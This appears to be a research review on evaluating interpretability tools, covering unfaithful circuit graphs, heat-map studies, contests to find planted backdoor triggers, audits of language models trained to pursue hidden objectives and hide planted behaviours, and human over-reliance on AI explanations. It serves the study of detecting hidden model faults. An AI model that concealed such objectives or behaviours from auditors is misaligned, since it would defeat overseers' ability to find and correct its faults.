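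A circuit diagram can leave out a step in a model's computation even when the transcoder behind it reproduces the model's activations on every input. Suppose a model's first layer copies an input x to a, and its second layer copies a to b, which is the answer. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that reads x and writes to both a and b. Its activations always match the original's, but its graph shows x leading straight to the answer. Setting a to zero distinguishes the two, because b falls to zero in the original but stays the same in the transcoder.

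Training favours the one-step version because the penalty is smaller for one feature that writes to two layers than for two features that write to one each. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a 2026 critique by Lange and colleagues, who argue that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. Ameisen and colleagues report a possible example themselves. When the model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over many layers. The cross-layer graph reduced this to a much shorter path, which is easier to read but misrepresents how the model works if the model uses the longer process.

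The labels can be ambiguous too. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responds to law and government in Texas. On this prompt, both "Texas" and "the government of Texas" would fit the features and the interventions. Distinguishing between the two labels would require other prompts, such as one about Texan food.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe the problem of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence could ever pick out one explanation. They consider this problem critical to understanding why the field is prone to false discoveries and to findings that vary or don't generalise. They propose treating an explanation like a statistical estimate, by comparing it with explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

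One reply is that a model may use several circuits at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths on almost every prompt, including the two-step route and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Two circuits that each fit the behaviour may therefore both be correct, in which case a good graph should contain both. This answers the objection only when interventions show that the model uses both. It doesn't help with the example of x, a and b, where one graph is wrong about the route.

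### Plausible findings in untrained networks

Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, some areas of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions, because the analysis tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI research, where heat maps, sparse autoencoders and even methods based on interventions can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

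Such a finding can be true even of a random network, because some of its neurons will happen to respond more to one kind of text than another. The mistake is to conclude that the network learned this response or that the response serves a purpose. The Dallas example is less open to this mistake than a label on a single feature, because an untrained model would not be expected to answer "Austin", or to switch to "Sacramento" when researchers changed the state.

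General scores don't have this protection. A circuit can reproduce most of a random network's output even if that output is meaningless. Running the same software on an untrained copy would show how high a score can be when the model has learned nothing. If a circuit in the trained model scored 0.9 and circuits of the same size in untrained copies typically scored 0.85, we could infer little from the 0.9 about what the model had learned.

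Another reply is that researchers may not need a complete or unique circuit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but now gives more attention to work likely to improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers have less text to check and more need to look inside the models.

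## How often do explanation tools find a fault that was planted?

In the larger studies, the best explanation tools led people or AI investigators to a planted fault about half the time. The best tools for language models prompted the model in varied ways, and tools that read its activations did worse. Success rates vary so much with the kind of fault and how researchers planted it that no single figure represents explanation tools in general.

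### What planting a fault makes possible

Researchers can test an explanation tool by planting a fault in a network during training and checking whether the tool finds it. For example, they might add a printed tag to every training X-ray of a young child's hand, so that the network learns to answer "young child" whenever the tag appears. To confirm that the network has learned this, they add the tag to other X-rays and count how often the answer changes.

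Planting faults also lets researchers measure how much a tool helps. They can ask one group to look for the fault with the tool and a similar group to look without it, then compare the groups' success rates. If some of the networks have no fault, they can count false alarms too. Few studies include both a comparison group and fault-free networks.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three misleading cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Their networks estimated age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or named dog breeds. They called a network faulty if adding the cue switched more than 85% of other pictures to the category linked with that cue, and normal if each cue switched fewer than 10%.

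The researchers compared heat maps using a standard similarity score, which is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. The "correct map" highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Good result | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged picture, against the correct map | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
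| Normal network, tagged picture, against the same map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty network against normal network, untagged picture | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

If a user already suspects the tag and chooses pictures that contain it, the explanations would highlight it. But the second row shows that they also highlight the tag considerably when the network ignores it, which could make a user reject a sound network. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly even when the user knew what to look for.

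The third row covers a user who has only ordinary pictures. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same maps for both networks. The other three methods produced rather different maps for the two networks, which seems at odds with the paper's conclusion that the maps give no warning of an unknown cue. However, a user with a single network has no normal copy to compare it with, and a map of an untagged picture cannot highlight the tag.

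These similarity scores are not success rates. To find out what people would do, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed network, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues, but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

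| Explanation | Normal, not told | Faulty, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Only people who had both TCAV and the warning leaned towards rejecting the faulty network. Heat maps had some effect, since people who saw them without the warning rated the faulty network a point lower than the normal one, while people with no explanation rated the two the same. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so someone who gives it has not necessarily noticed the cue.

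*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation tools may detect unknown cues. It proposes a measure that works for every type of tool.

### Naming the trigger from a picture

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 and asked people to identify them instead of rating the network. Each fault made the network give one particular wrong label when a certain trigger was present. Four triggers were small pasted images, four were visual styles applied to the whole photograph, and four were ordinary objects. For example, the network learned to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. The pasted images and styles caused the wrong label in 82–100% of test photographs, and the objects in 31–43%.

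The researchers first tested 16 heat-map methods on photographs that contained a pasted trigger. Most struggled to highlight the trigger better than an edge detector did. The test favoured the methods, because someone looking for an unknown fault would not have photographs containing its trigger.

The main test used nine tools that need no such photographs. Some generate pictures that push the network towards a chosen label, as feature visualisation does, and others search a collection of natural images for ones that do. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its pictures per fault and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people were right 49% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools together and did slightly better than any group with a single tool, though the difference could be due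 to chance.

No tool worked for the four style triggers. If people were only guessing on those, the best tool's rate on the other eight triggers would have been (12 × 49% − 4 × 12.5%) ÷ 8, or about 67%. Pictures of neurons inside the network were less helpful than pictures of the output neuron for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks usually recognise a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the pictures showed features unrelated to the trigger.

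The test was easier than a real search because people chose from a list that contained the right answer, and the researchers had pointed each tool at the affected label. The owner of a suspicious network would have no such list and would have to check 1,000 labels.

### The competitions

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest with two tasks. In the first, one entry beat the 49% record. In the second, teams had to name four secret objects that acted as triggers, using any method but with no list to choose from. Five entries made 20 guesses in total, and 15 were right.

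| Entry | Correct guesses out of 4 |
|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 4 |
| TextCAVs | 4 |
| FEUD | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | 3 |
| SNAFUE | 1 |

This is a strong result because random guessing would almost never name the right object, although four faults in one network are a small sample. Both methods that found all four triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one, which many users don't have. The comparison helps a great deal because anything that influences both networks is probably not the planted fault. No entry solved the problem of style triggers.

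Entrants did worse in a 2023 contest on language models. They knew the unwanted outputs and had to recover the planted text that triggered them. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that the best entries recovered about 16% of it, roughly as much as a simple program that sampled sentences similar to known examples. Many other texts triggered the same outputs, and entrants found it hard to tell these from the planted ones. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists further contests, including a series of 27 tasks run by NIST between 2020 and 2024.

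### Three teams out of four

In a 2025 "auditing game", Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sparse autoencoder was one of the techniques the teams used.

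Three out of four is 75%, but four trials are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Suppose every team has the same chance p of success. The usual 95% range excludes any value of p for which a result at least this high, or at least this low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

- Lower end: the chance of three or more successes is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴. This equals 2.5% when p is about 19.4%.
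- Upper end: the chance of three or fewer successes is 1 − p⁴. This equals 2.5% when p is about 99.4%.

The game is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Thirty successes in 40 trials would also give 75%, but with a range of about 59% to 87%. Even that larger sample would describe only this model and this objective, since all the teams investigated the same model. The teams also had several techniques, so the result is not a success rate for sparse autoencoders or any other single tool. The game does show that a team can find a hidden objective without knowing beforehand what it is.

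### AuditBench: reading activations or asking questions

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat the search as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some behaviours, such as excessive flattery, appeared in many ordinary answers, and others appeared only in particular contexts. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to disclose the behaviour. Combining each behaviour with each planting method and each training method gave 56 models.

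The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times per tool, so each figure in this table is based on 896 runs.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
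| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied settings in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer has to start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The study does not report how well ten guesses would do by chance. A list of common chatbot flaws would match some of the behaviours without any investigation, so a tool helps only if its success rate is higher than the chat-only rate.

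The three best tools all test the model by prompting it, without examining its internals. In each, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the investigator reads the results. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three tools scored about 35%, no better than ordinary chat. Much of the benefit therefore came from the number and variety of the prompts.

The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In models given the weaker training against disclosure, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents, but made almost no difference when they had planted it with conversations. In models given the stronger training, the tools lowered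 the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The average effect across the four groups of models was close to zero.

Results were more encouraging in individual cases. One model had a hidden slant on a policy topic. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. The count was 15 for two of the questioning tools.

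A tool could also provide good evidence that the investigator failed to use. On one model, the sparse autoencoder showed features closely related to the planted behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about the topic and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools, so these rates depend on the investigator as well as the tool.

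### When the model's own explanation is true, missing or false

Questioning a model works only if its answers contain useful information. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model used a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten attributes listed. Some models were also trained to explain their decisions with the true rule, some with a false one, and the rest were not trained to explain them.

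An AI tester saw ten of the model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. The rules gave roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
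| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Attribution graphs | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for an explanation worked best when the explanation was true, but was slightly harmful when it was false. Relevance patching, a gradient-based method, helped in all three conditions, and the last three tools rarely did. When Zhong and colleagues looked into why, they found that gradient scores largely reflected whether the rule used an attribute, while logit-lens scores depended mainly on which attribute it was, whether or not the rule used it.

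However, knowing the form of the rule helped nearly as much as the best internal tool. A simple program that was given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%. The internal tool had a clearer advantage in identifying which attributes mattered, which a user may care about more than exact predictions.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. Across 32 wordings of the question, the model was almost always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The tool revealed information that questioning the model did not. But the much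 stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an investigator with a capable model may need the tool less.

More training did not reliably improve these descriptions. Scores on every test rose at first, but scores on two of them later fell, even as the descriptions got better at letting a second network rebuild the activations, which was what the training rewarded.

### Alarms about healthy networks

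Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and the investigator always makes ten guesses, so the study can't show how often the investigator would report a serious fault in a healthy model. That rate matters a lot when faults are rare.

Suppose a company checks 100 networks, 5 of which are faulty. Its tool catches 60% of faulty networks and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
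|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Healthy | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 12.5 | 87.5 | 100 |

Only 3 of the 12.5 expected alarms, or 24%, are real, so an alarm alone doesn't show that a network is faulty. The tool is still useful, because a network with an alarm is almost five times as likely to be faulty as one picked at random. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would make 76% of the alarms real, while raising the catch rate from 60% to 100% would make only 34% real. A developer could therefore gain more by reducing false alarms than by finding more faults.

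### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that planting usually creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer. Researchers also tend to plant a fault by briefly training the network on one subject, which can leave that subject active in the network even when the input is unrelated. A tool can then find the fault by searching for activity that seems out of place.

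Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a fault is planted affects how often tools find it. They trained harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, into small language models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural habit might develop, and 16.3% when a new model had learned the habit from the answers of a model that already had it. Most of the tools' best results also required a copy of the model from before the habit was planted.

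The most direct evidence comes from faults that were not planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, a model misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30. The researchers then gave an AI tester a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The tester did no better with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or written descriptions of activations than it did by reading the conversation alone, and two other AI testers gave the same overall result.

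In these cases, nothing in the activations looked out of place, because the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the written descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of some edits may have been impossible to predict without trying them, and they did not let the tester do so. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also says that internal tools do not yet clearly help AI investigators, but it relies on the same study.

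Planted faults can also be harder to find than accidental ones. The AuditBench models had extra training not to disclose their faults, which a model with an accidental fault would not normally have. Researchers often choose triggers that are missing from ordinary test data, whereas the copyright marks and X-ray letters that heat maps exposed were in the pictures people were examining.

Planting a fault can also damage a network in ways that hide the fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they had become worse at general conversation. Some gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, because they had been trained to answer with a single word. The researchers then retrained the models by a gentler method. The logit lens's ability to find the rule improved most in the models that regained the most general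 ability. They saw a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. These are correlations, so something other than the damage may have made the faults harder to read.

Tools that look for unusual activations probably find planted faults more easily than naturally occurring ones, and the difference may be large. For other tools, it is unclear which kind is easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting the same fault in several ways and reporting the results for each, because a tool that does well on one version may fail on another.

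In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour to find out whether the model already had it. The method worked for planted behaviours and for some that had arisen naturally, and it did not require knowing what triggers them. However, the auditor has to suspect a behaviour first to supply the examples. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

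## Do explanations help people notice when a network is wrong?

Explanations usually do little to help people notice that a network is wrong, although they have helped in some tasks where people could check the explanations. Someone searching a network for a planted fault already suspects there is something to find, whereas a doctor with one X-ray and one suggested diagnosis has to decide whether to accept that answer.

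An explanation can affect how well a person predicts the network's answers, how often the person decides correctly with the network's help, and how often the person refuses that help when the network errs. It can improve one of these and make another worse. Suppose a network is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people readier to accept whatever it answers:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
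|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers refused (out of 20) | 10 | 2 |
| Correct judgements (out of 100) | 66 | 74 |

With the explanation, people make more correct judgements but catch only 2 mistakes instead of 10. If the network were right in only 50 cases and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the explanation would reduce their correct judgements from 60 to 50. Overall accuracy alone therefore can't show whether people noticed the mistakes.

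### Predicting what the network will answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps help people predict a network's answers, in an online experiment with 1,150 people. Each person saw three batches of five pictures with the network's answers, and most also saw a heat map for each picture. After each batch, everyone predicted the network's answers to seven new pictures without heat maps. One comparison group never saw maps. Another saw maps of eye-catching areas that had nothing to do with the network, in case any coloured overlay made people pay more attention.

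Each of the three tasks used a different network. One distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, another sorted two kinds of leaf that people could not tell apart by shape, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the share of correct predictions after the last batch, where guessing would give 50%. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of a picture.

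| Heat map during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Eye-catching areas | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient map | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three batches, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions on huskies and wolves, and gradient maps and SmoothGrad did so on leaves. No method helped with foxes.

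In the husky experiment, Colin and colleagues chose pictures so that the network was wrong on half of them, so a person who always named the real animal would have predicted its answer only 50% of the time. To reach 84%, people must have foreseen at least about two-thirds of the network's mistakes, even if they predicted all its correct answers (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84). They had learned a simple rule about the background, which the heat maps highlighted.

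Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on foxes because a heat map shows where the network's evidence is in the image but not what that evidence is. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know which ear shape counts towards which answer. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two categories looked more alike. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and three are too few to confirm the explanation. A standard measure of faithfulness, based on deleting the highlighted pixels, did not predict which maps would help people.

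### Heat maps beside biased medical advice

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study from 2023 in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues directly tested whether people reject bad advice. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients' breathing had failed because of pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with advice from an AI model. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

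For three of the six patients, the advice came from a deliberately biased model. One model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted bone, whose density reveals age. Another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its heat map highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the advice changed that figure.

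| Model | Advice alone | Advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, which should have raised an alarm, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The maps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% range from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit. They may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave over a third of the harm.

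Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. A clinician who sees highlighted bone has to realise that bone density indicates a patient's age, then suspect that the model is using age as a shortcut. Medical training covers the first step better than the second.

Heat maps also added little in an experiment where 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps. The last gain was not statistically significant. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the experiment at low risk of bias.

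### How a convincing picture could raise trust in a wrong answer

Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, quoted in the World Economic Forum article, warns that explanations make both experts and non-experts overconfident in a system's advice. Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits one's beliefs, may be one reason. Suppose a network labels a husky "wolf" and the heat map covers the animal's muzzle and ears. The viewer, with "wolf" already in mind, looks there for wolf-like features and finds some, because the two animals have similar faces. The viewer does not see the map for "husky", which might cover the same area.

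We can work out how much such a map should change the viewer's mind. Say the network is right 80% of the time, and its map covers the face for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with such a map is right is:

- 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.82

The map should raise the viewer's confidence from 80% to 82%. If their confidence rises to 95% instead, it is 13 percentage points higher than the map justifies.

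*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) looked for this bias in 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the network's answer, with the species name hidden, and judged whether the answer was correct. They accepted 72% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, nobody judged the answers without an explanation, because the hidden names would have left them no basis for judging. Participants may simply have tended to answer "correct".

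In another task, Grad-CAM maps gave people some idea of which species the network preferred, but almost no help in judging whether to trust it. People saw maps for four species side by side and picked the species they thought was correct. They chose correctly 71% of the time when the network was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which species the network had chosen, they answered correctly for 54% of the pictures it got wrong.

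Experiments with a comparison condition give a better test of persuasion. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing a heat map or written explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. People became surer after the explanation but no more accurate, as we would expect if explanations persuade people, although a third look at the same puzzle might have raised their confidence anyway.

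The effect also appears with language models. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which they could only notice by reading it. So a rival account, that people hardly read explanations and take their fluency or mere presence as a sign of competence, can't fully explain the results. But the evidence is thin, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

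Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation using maths, physics and chemistry exam questions that were too hard for most participants. There were five groups of 25 people, and half of the AI's answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
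|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while the reasoning text and one-sided arguments just made people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, whereas an explanation that only persuaded would raise both by about the same amount.

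The apparent advantage of two-sided arguments in catching mistakes is also uncertain. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is roughly √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 100), or 7 points. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is 7.3 points, barely more than one standard error.

People accepted 87% of the answers whose reasoning text they rated as helpful, although only half of all the answers were right. This does fit the persuasion account, but people who already believed an answer may have been more inclined to rate its explanation as helpful.

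*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that extremely persuasive explanations did about as much damage as mildly persuasive ones, which suggests that persuasion may not be the main problem. Of the people who saw only the AI's predictions, 30% were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with both kinds of persuasive explanation.

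The account also fits the clinicians' results poorly. It predicts that heat maps would make biased advice more harmful, but the best estimate is that they made it slightly less harmful. The harm came from the advice itself, and the maps did not remove it. Other experiments may differ, since *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than errors in text did.

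### The average effect, and the cases where explanations helped

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined experiments from 27 articles. AI advice with an explanation improved people's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no advice, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation. With an effect of 0.09, a random person given explanations would outperform a random person given only the advice about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the most carefully run studies, and 0.28 in those at high risk of bias. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation.

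This average includes some clear successes. Cohen and colleagues repeated their comparison with 80 people, using logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
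| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who saw the language model's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy exceeded the AI's 60%. The gain in overall accuracy is well supported, but the gain in catching mistakes is less certain because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for both outcomes, which suggests a copying error. Even this group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

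On visual puzzles, by contrast, a separate experiment with 100 people found no benefit from explanations beyond the AI's answer. A likely reason for the difference is that a reader can check each step of a written argument against the text of an LSAT question. People could see the puzzles too, but those without AI solved only 24.6% of them, so many may not have been able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

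Explanations also helped in other studies when they gave people something to check or information they lacked. In the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues found that links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. Explanations gave little help to people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little useful information that people had not already used.

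Feedback may help for the same reason, because people who learn the correct answer after each case can find out when to trust an explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the result was 0.30 standard deviations better, though the 95% range of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback and none assigned it at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

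General expertise seems to matter less than being able to check the particular explanation. The clinicians were experts in lungs but had no practice in spotting a model's shortcuts, whereas ordinary internet users learned the husky network's rule from 15 pictures. Personality may matter too. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations made people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking less likely to over-rely on it, but made people who do enjoy it more likely to.

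Some positive results can't show whether explanations help people notice a network's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only alongside correct advice, so anything that made people trust the advice more would have raised their accuracy.

People's preferences, like the ratings in Hase and Bansal's experiment, are a poor guide to what helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people a language model's reasoning in six formats, after inserting a single error into some of the texts. People preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a series of smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred.

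### Models built to be interpretable

Some researchers respond to these problems by building models whose answers come from steps that a person can follow. A heat map of an ordinary network can be unfaithful, whereas an interpretable model's explanation is part of its calculation. BagNet, for example, scores small regions of a picture separately for each category, adds up the scores and chooses the category with the highest total. Suppose a photograph of a husky has two regions:

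| Region | Score for "wolf" | Score for "husky" |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3 | 0.5 |
| Face | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

BagNet classifies the image as a wolf. The table shows that without the snow's scores the classification would have been husky, by 2.5 to 1, so readers don't need a separate method to estimate the snow's contribution. But a neural network still produces each region's score, so the table does not explain why snow counts as evidence for a wolf.

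Prototype models compare parts of a picture with stored patches from training photographs. ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarity scores for these patches, and ProtoTree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a patch is present. Kim and colleagues included both in HIVE, along with BagNet. These are the results for birds:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
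| Right answers accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct choice among four when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

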